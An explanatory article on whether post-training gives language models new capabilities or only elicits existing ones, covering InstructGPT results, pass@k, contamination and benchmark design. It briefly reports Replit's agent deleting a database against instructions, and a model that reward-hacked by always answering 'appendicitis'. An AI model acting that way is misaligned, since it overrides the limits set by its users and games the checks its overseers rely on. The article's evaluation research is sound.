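# Instruction following, error reduction and long context: does post-training add capability or improve surface behaviour?

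## What is post-training, and what are these refinements meant to improve?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining, and it shapes how the model answers. Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to do what a prompt asks, make fewer mistakes and handle longer documents. The chatbots most people know were made this way. Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes existing ones easier to use and better presented.

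### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and doesn't involve anyone making requests of the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

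The model that pretraining produces is called the base model. It can hold a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use, because it treats a request as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models built from the base model GPT-3, and compared the two on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." In the published sample, GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same sort, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, which would be a sensible continuation on a web page that listed such exercises. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, said that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants done.

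*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the full study of these models, gives a subtler example. The researchers showed GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. In the printed sample, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, though it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT answered in full sentences, but its answer was slightly wrong.

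Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as keeping the next-token objective but changing the data to a blend of good general text, mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and long documents. For Llama 3, for example, Meta gave new datasets a 30% weight and kept 70% for the ordinary pretraining mix. Laboratories use the term differently, and mid-training now overlaps with post-training because developers include instruction data in both. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that even a small amount of instruction data in mid-training, such as 1% of the training samples, greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. A recent "base" model may therefore have seen many requests followed by good answers, which makes comparisons of base and tuned models harder to interpret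 than in 2022.

Post-training proper usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response that the model should give, and train the model to make those responses more probable. When the prompts cover many kinds of request, practitioners call it instruction tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as

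$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response in the demonstration, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the demonstrations. The formula leaves open where the responses come from. Li and Liu think this matters more than the method's reputation for mere imitation, since developers can take demonstrations from a stronger model or from a long search, and these may contain behaviour that the model in training would rarely or never have produced.

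Preference optimisation works from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt (between four and nine of them, in the InstructGPT work). A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings: it gives each response a score, and the gap between two scores is the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point:

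$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the reference model, $R$ is the reward, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Li and Liu point out that when $\beta$ is large, training mostly moves probability among responses that the reference model could already give. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, and also uses a reference model to limit drift.

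Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of human judgment to check a model's answers. The model samples answers to mathematics or coding problems, and the program rewards those that match the known result or pass the tests. Developers of leading models now routinely use rewards for successful outcomes. According to the newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models to reason at length before answering and rewarded the reasoning that led to successful output, but disclosed little else about how it built them.

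### The three refinements

Following instructions means attempting the task the user set and keeping to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Error reduction covers all wrong answers, particularly hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucinations on tasks such as summarising, where the output should only use information from the supplied text. GPT-3 added invented material in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

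The third refinement is a longer context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. The InstructGPT models had a window of about 2,000 tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, advertises up to a million for its M3 model and credits a new design of the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in the input to one another. Developers now usually extend the window in mid-training, because this requires large amounts of long text and often changes to the model itself, such as how it encodes each token's position. The question about post-training still applies, because developers train an existing language model for a comparatively short time and then announce that it can do more, but a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well.

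Laboratories advertise these improvements together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since released the models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model understands users' intentions better and keeps the original constraints when a user sends a message mid-task, whereas earlier models sometimes took such a message as a new goal and lost them. Its error rate on an internal hallucination test was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test that hides eight similar requests in a very long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them, Astra scored 96.3% at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

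These large gains help buyers choose a model, but they are much less useful for working out what post-training does, because OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together and gives no figures for the same base model before and after each stage. Software outside the model also makes the effect of post-training harder to isolate. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows, which helps with long jobs regardless of what the model has learned.

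### The small model that raters preferred

The InstructGPT study is older and its models are weak by current standards, but unlike the Astra release, it compares tuned and untuned models of the same architecture, at three sizes. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The training sets were small, with roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Raters compared each model's output with that of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The small InstructGPT model did better against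 this baseline than the large GPT-3 did. When raters compared InstructGPT and GPT-3 directly at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time.

The design is fairly sound. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. Raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The ratings are still somewhat uncertain because the training raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and had to guess what each prompt's writer had wanted.

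The mix of requests matters more for interpreting the results. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. A model that writes a passable story when asked for one will beat a larger model that responds with more story prompts, even if the larger model knows far more.

Other tests in the same study support this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training to test whether learning generalises. An out-of-distribution task is a different kind of task from those in training, not just a new example of the same kind. The customer prompts in the preference test were new examples of a familiar kind. The benchmarks below are less similar to what the contractors rewarded, and on them the preferred small model scores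 far lower than the large one. All scores are out of 100, and only the prompts in the last row contain worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the plausible continuation) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD v2 (answer from a passage) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP (reason over a passage) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |
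| SST (judge sentiment) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| SST with 15 worked examples in the prompt | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |

Tuning did not change the small model's score on HellaSwag and made it worse at reading passages and at translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. Tuning seems to add 22 points on the sentiment test, but the base model already had this ability. It gains 25 points from fifteen examples in its prompt, and the tuned model has no advantage when given the same examples. The evidence is less clear on a pronoun-resolution test, where the small model's gain from tuning shrank from 12.5 points to about 6 when the prompt included examples. The test has only 104 questions, so neither figure is firm.

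Tuning also did not make the small model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, its share of true answers went from 31% to 30% under the standard prompt. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the same method raised the share from 28% to 71%. The preference result therefore shows that a little training can make a weak model far more useful for everyday requests, but the benchmark scores are strong evidence that the weak model has not caught up with the strong one in knowledge or reasoning.

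OpenAI explained the gains by saying that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. Its argument was that tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The compute figures are consistent with this, since training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Similar reasoning underlies the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. This reasoning is only suggestive, because a small training budget limits how much a model can learn but doesn't show what it learned.

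Better prompting closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and the tuned model of the same size. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would behave like an assistant. With the best prompt they found, raters' preference for the tuned model fell from 85% to 71%. Training may have added something that explains the remaining gap, or a better prompt, or generating several responses and picking the best, might have closed it too.

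## What would count as a new capability rather than better behaviour?

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 mathematics questions correctly before post-training and 70 afterwards. At least four changes could produce the 30 extra correct answers.

The model may have learned a format. If the grading program reads only boxed answers, a model that writes the right number in the middle of a sentence scores zero. Training it to use the box raises its score without improving its mathematics. The model may also have become more reliable, so it nearly always solves problems it used to solve one time in three. It may have gained knowledge, such as a theorem missing from its pretraining text. Or it may have acquired a new procedure, a method it could not carry out before.

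Real gains often mix these. Learning a new procedure is clearly a new mathematical capability, unlike learning to use the box. Whether better reliability counts as one is disputed, and the answer depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language from what they do with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt this distinction to language models. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material may fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI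 researchers look out for success without competence but tend to overlook competence in systems that fail.

A test can hide a model's competence by also requiring a skill it isn't meant to measure. For example, a grammar test might show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. The model then has to follow an instruction about sentences as well as track the grammar. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which often gives better results. Limited computation can also hide competence, because a model that must answer at once fails some problems it can solve by writing out intermediate steps.

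*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its response to a prompt as its performance. Researchers can then measure whether instruction tuning changes competence or performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base and chat versions of the same models and found that tuning improved performance on language tasks but did not significantly change measured competence. The tests covered grammar, word forms and concepts, which base models learn well from ordinary text, so the result may not extend to long calculations.

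The definition of competence doesn't specify the "ideal conditions". Philosophers have long analysed being able to do something as meaning that you would succeed if you tried. Similarly, a language model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. An output counts as an attempt at addition, whether or not the model has intentions, if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also give 57 for 24 + 34, so the correct answer was a coincidence. A similar test detects memorised answers.

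On this account, post-training can change how often a model attempts a task or how often its attempts succeed. In the moon-landing example, InstructGPT attempted the explanation and GPT-3 did not. If some prompt would have made GPT-3 explain the landing equally well, tuning changed the model's behaviour without adding a capability. But researchers can always try another prompt, and this account gives no rule for when to stop.

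### Accessible support

A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Every sequence of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of any provable theorem that fits in the model's output. If a nonzero chance of producing a behaviour counted as a capability, every model would have nearly every capability. To avoid this, Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, training and drift from the reference model. They use "capability elicitation" to mean making behaviours in this set more probable, and "capability creation" to mean changing which behaviours the set contains.

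They describe four regimes, according to how far the target behaviour lies from what the base model already does.

| Regime | What the base model does | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that make it the default |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in a large sample | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
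| Barrier-crossing discovery | Seldom gets through the chain of unlikely steps that leads to it | Search, tools, or rewards for useful intermediate steps |
| Unsupported | Has no practical route to it | New data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture |

Li and Liu class much instruction following, format control and style as demonstration-covered elicitation. They think tail reweighting is most easily mistaken for capability creation, because it can produce large benchmark gains. They agree that reinforcement learning can create capabilities but credit the whole system, since the reward depends on search, tools or interaction to expose solutions that ordinary sampling would have missed.

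The boundaries between the regimes are less firm than they look in the table. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator. They define the unsupported regime by a probability of zero, but a softmax never gives zero, so in practice the regime is the low end of a continuous range of probabilities. A solution behind a barrier also has a small probability, and would turn up in a large enough sample.

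The mathematics of tail reweighting is simple. The reinforcement learning objective that rewards good responses and penalises drift from the reference model has an exact solution:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,026, for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model starts with a 0.001 chance of answering correctly, then after training the chance is

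$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}026}{0.001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.999} \approx 0.96$$

If training turns an answer the model gave once in a thousand attempts into its usual answer, the benchmark score rises by almost 96 points, even though the model could already produce that answer. If the starting chance had been one in a billion, the same training would have raised it to only about one in 50,000.

Training adds $1/\beta = 10$ to the log odds of a correct answer. A chance of 0.001 goes from −6.9 to 3.1, well above even, while a chance of one in a billion goes from −20.7 to only −10.7. Training reaches even odds when the starting chance is about 1 in 22,000, so small differences between base models near that value can lead to large differences after training.

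The formula describes an ideal end point and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Its result also depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer would rise to about 33%. Some developers drop the penalty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, left it out of the objective in their experiments, and without it the formula sets no ceiling. Training is still limited in practice because the model has to produce a correct answer before the program can reward it. With eight samples per problem, as in their training, a model with a 0.001 chance of success produces a correct answer about 0.8% of the times it visits the problem. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it would almost certainly never produce one.

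### Pass@k: counting the attempts

The usual way to look for rare successes is to draw many samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each sample independently has a chance $p$ of being correct, pass@k for a single problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The next table compares pass@k with the effect of ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$.

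| Chance per sample before training | After ideal training | Pass@10 before training | Pass@1,000 before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

Researchers have to estimate $p$ from a limited number of samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced an early code-writing model named Codex, like OpenAI's later coding tool. They drew $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and calculated

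$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ samples, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if one of ten samples is correct, the formula gives a pass@10 of 1, because one of the ten attempts solved the problem, while substituting $c/n$ gives 0.65.

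Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle, someone who already has the tests and can pick out the working sample. Their best model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100 samples. When they chose among the 100 by average token probability instead of running the tests, it solved 44.5%. A user who couldn't check the answers would therefore miss most of the gain from the extra samples.

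Pass@k works well for code, because a random program almost never passes a good set of tests, but it is unreliable when a model can guess the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. A model that had not had reinforcement learning on these problems solved every one within 8,192 samples. A program that guessed evenly among 30 values would be right 3.3% of the time and would reach a pass@100 of about 97%. Tests of factual knowledge have the same problem, because a few hundred guesses will usually include the correct year for any event in the past century.

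Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. On mathematics tasks that differed from those in training, the starting model solved 15% of problems at least a fifth of the time but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time. For the best model they trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 34% and 23%. A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes sound solutions that the model finds only occasionally, and these are evidence of latent ability.

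Another remedy is CoT-Pass@k, which counts an answer only if a second model approves the written reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions. When they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone, three judge models approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the damaged solutions, and 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged ones. This is strong evidence that these judges cannot tell whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or luck.

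### Format, reliability and new combinations

The effect of learning to state answers in the expected form is hard to remove from real results, even though a model that learned only this should be easy to classify. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a strict score, which counted correct answers only in the trained format, and a lenient score, which counted them in any form. Short training mainly strengthened formatting. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain that format doesn't explain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and Heckel first adapted every model, including the base model, to the benchmark's format. The gap between base and fine-tuned models then largely disappeared. But the adaptation changed the models' weights, so it may have taught the base model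 more than the format.

Lenient scoring is a fair first check, and probabilities can help where a model gives no readable answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may be unable to answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required format, yet still show that it can do the reasoning through the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings. Writing out intermediate steps differs from putting an answer in a box because it gives the model more computation. It still counts as elicitation, though, if a simple prompt gets the base model to write out the steps too.

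A model that goes from 60% to 99% is harder to classify, partly because 60% is ambiguous. If the model always solved the same 60% of the problems and never the rest, it can now solve problems it couldn't before. If it instead solved every problem 60% of the time, five attempts and a checker would already have given $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. Without a checker, taking the most common answer from about 130 independent samples would have done the same. By Li and Liu's criterion, this second case is plainly elicitation, and training has only reduced the number of samples the user needs.

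The argument for calling reliability a capability is that it determines whether a model can finish long tasks. On a task with 20 steps that must all be right, a model with 60% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and a model with 99% accuracy succeeds 82% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that once accuracy per step is high, small improvements greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. If accuracy is constant and the model can't correct mistakes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is about 1 step at 60% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. These lengths are only illustrative, because real models' accuracy varies during a task and they sometimes fix their errors.

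Wang and colleagues define capability by success rate. They count a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible with no successes in 128 samples, and as within the model's capability if the rate is at least 12.5%, which gives one expected success in eight samples. A problem with five steps at 30% each has a success rate of $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, which is below the lower threshold. Raising each step to 70% gives $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, which is above the upper one. In their experiment, training on single steps moved 22.6% of the longer problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 samples above the upper threshold. Average success on the problems that moved reached 60%.

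On the other side, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as independent of capability. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had risen much more. However, they use "reliability" to mean something other than how often each step succeeds. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the probability of success, so a model that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. Their results show that higher average accuracy doesn't make a model predictable, but they don't settle whether making each step succeed more often gives a model a new ability.

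Whether training appears to create a capability or elicit an existing one depends on how many samples are drawn. At a success rate of 0.0024, the five-step problem has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 samples and a 91% chance in 1,000. A researcher who stops at 128 samples is therefore likely to conclude that training created the capability, while one who continues to 1,000 is likely to conclude that training elicited it. The length of each attempt also matters. Taşaltı and colleagues found that letting models write more tokens per answer could raise pass@64 by more than 50 points.

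The right number of attempts to allow depends on the use. For a programmer with good tests and easy retries, a thousand attempts may be reasonable, which makes better reliability a convenience. An agent that can delete a company's database, as Replit's assistant did despite instructions forbidding it, gets one attempt. There, it makes sense to call reliability part of the capability, as long as the claim includes the number of attempts and doesn't imply that the model has learned a new method.

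Combining two known skills for the first time comes closer to a new method. Suppose a base model can decode a simple cipher 90% of the time and add two numbers 90% of the time, but has never added numbers written in the cipher. If the task requires only those two skills, the model should succeed about 81% of the time. If it succeeds much less often, it lacks something beyond the two skills. If post-training then raises the rate to 81% without improving either skill, the model has learned to combine them. Under Li and Liu's criterion, this would be creation only if the base model could not have found the combination within the chosen budget.

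Prompts complicate the test. Telling the base model to decode first and then add might produce the right answer, but the person who wrote the prompt has supplied the plan. A fairer comparison would give both models the same general instruction, such as "work step by step", and count a prompt that spells out the order of the steps as help.

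## How can a test tell a real gain from practice for the test?

Developers often train a model on material that resembles the benchmarks they later report. A higher score may mean that the test questions were in the training data, that the model trained on enough similar questions to learn what kind of answer scores well, or that it improved at the underlying skill. Researchers can separate these explanations by making the test less like the training data and by comparing models that have had equal practice.

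### How new is the test?

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, includes one about James, who writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. A model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, which is 624. If the model has trained on this problem, researchers can create a new test in at least five ways.

| What is new | Example | How practice could still explain success |
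|---|---|---|
| The item | A different story with similar arithmetic | The model has practised this type of problem |
| The wording | The letter problem, rephrased | The model recognises the original |
| The range of values | 3,847-page letters to 212 friends | The model has practised long multiplication |
| The type of task | Finding the mistake in a pupil's solution | The training data included marked homework |
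| The domain | Working out a drug dose from a patient's weight | The training data included medical exercises |

Success on tests further down the table is generally better evidence of a general skill. But the order is rough, because a model may handle a new domain and still fail on an old problem in new words.

Testing on new types of task goes back to FLAN, an early instruction-tuning project at Google (2021). Its researchers grouped their datasets by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension, and kept a whole group out of training before testing on it. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that a larger successor, Scaling Flan, left out 44 tasks related to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, so that MMLU could serve as a held-out test.

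Success on a held-out cluster shows that training carried over to tasks it did not include, but the base model may already have had the ability. Tuning may have taught the model to treat an instruction as a request, which would make many of its existing abilities easier to use at once.

### Leaked questions

Developers can search their training data for contamination, which means test questions or close copies of them. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of post-trained models, exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training data, but they can write a new test.

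For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K's problems in number of steps and size of answer. Answer size matters because models can solve a problem with small numbers but fail the same problem with large ones. People asked to pick the new problem out of a set of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

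Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that gave more probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to drop more (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the models that dropped could solve unfamiliar problems. Microsoft's small Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new set.

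This is good evidence that contamination modestly inflated some scores but could not explain most of what these models could do. However, GSM1k only tests whether a model can solve new items. A model that has practised thousands of similar word problems would do well on both sets, so the comparison cannot detect that kind of preparation.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Instruction data can help with a benchmark without containing any of its test questions. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined the data used to tune Alpaca and Vicuna, two early instruction-tuned models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of the RTE task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA by 10.6% on that task. Alpaca's data contained no RTE examples, and it beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two tuned models differ in other ways, so this only hints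 that a few dozen examples can matter.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining. Among models with equal pretraining compute, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

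The researchers then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, which left newer models with an estimated advantage of −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The GSM8K result therefore rules out an advantage close to the original 19 points, but not one of 5 points.

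The study's most convincing experiment kept the questions but changed the answer format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, and newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options A to D and had the models choose a letter, newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU, they replaced the letter choices with probability comparisons, and the advantage disappeared. Newer models had apparently become better at lettered multiple choice without knowing much more.

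Equal tuning did not remove every gap. It reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The researchers suggest that their tuning data suited these tests less well. For example, MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the tuning data had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant, which supports their explanation for that test. They ran no similar check for MATH, where the newer models may simply have been better at hard mathematics.

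These comparisons are between generations of models, not between one model before and after post-training. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned 61 models, including many such pairs, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked any two models in the same order about 76% of the time before this tuning and about 88% of the time after it. On one set of short factual questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B initially ranked first and its instruction-tuned version 17th. After both received the same tuning, they ranked first and second. Here post-training had lowered the score, probably by changing how the model phrased its answers, and a little tuning on the task mostly reversed the loss.

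Equal tuning measures what Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call a model's potential, meaning how well it does after adaptation. This makes it harder to tell what post-training adds, because 600,000 mathematics examples could themselves teach a base model some mathematics. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to adapt models with much less outside information. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. Then they had it answer each test question 32 times and rewarded the most common answer, without checking whether it was right.

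This adaptation removed most of the gap between base and fine-tuned models, as described earlier. On mathematics benchmarks, published fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led their base model by an average of 27 points. The second stage could only reinforce answers that the model already favoured, so most of the mathematics must have come from the base model. The result is therefore stronger evidence of elicitation than tuning on solved problems would be. When Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, accuracy was nearly the same on both, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

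One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after equal practice, so the method can detect an advantage that such practice doesn't remove. The model had learned from the worked answers of a much stronger model, which Li and Liu identify as a possible source of new behaviour. The method can also fail badly. On a set of clinical cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time always earned the reward.

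### Small changes in wording and numbers

Perturbation tests change a question slightly and check whether the model still succeeds. Some benchmarks use small programs to generate a new version of each problem, with different numbers, on each run. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, does something similar with templates made from GSM8K problems. If accuracy falls when the numbers change, the model may have memorised the originals, or the new arithmetic may be harder. Keeping the answers about the same size, as in GSM1k, helps to separate these explanations.

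The usual starting point for testing instruction following is IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) extended it into IFEval++ by adding "cousin prompts" that differ from the originals in small details. The paper tested 46 models and found that they often followed one version of a request and failed another. Frontier models now score almost perfectly on the original IFEval, so this weakness doesn't show in their headline scores.

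A model can fail a cousin prompt for reasons other than the wording. Suppose it satisfies any given prompt 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If its failures are independent, it will satisfy all of ten cousins only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time, the same as for ten repeats of the original prompt. Researchers should therefore repeat the original as a control. A model that passes all the repeats but fails many of the cousins is sensitive to wording, and may have learned the benchmark's usual phrasing instead of the instruction. The benchmark IFBench is a harder test because it uses kinds of constraint that were absent from training.

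### Judges who like long answers

A simple program can't tell whether an essay is insightful, so many benchmarks use people or another language model as judges. Language-model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, to the first of two answers, and to answers they generated themselves. Post-training often makes answers longer and better organised, which may raise a judged score even when the content is no better.

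Two widely used rankings try to correct for this. AlpacaEval has a language model compare answers, and its length-controlled version estimates what the result would be if the answers were equally long. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people, and its style control also adjusts for formatting such as headings and lists. The basic idea is to split the log odds of winning into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma d$$

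Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is how much longer A's answers are, and $\gamma$ measures how much judges favour length. If A wins 70% of comparisons, its log odds of winning are 0.85. If extra length accounts for 0.5 of that, 0.35 remains, and A would win about 59% of comparisons at equal length. The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful.

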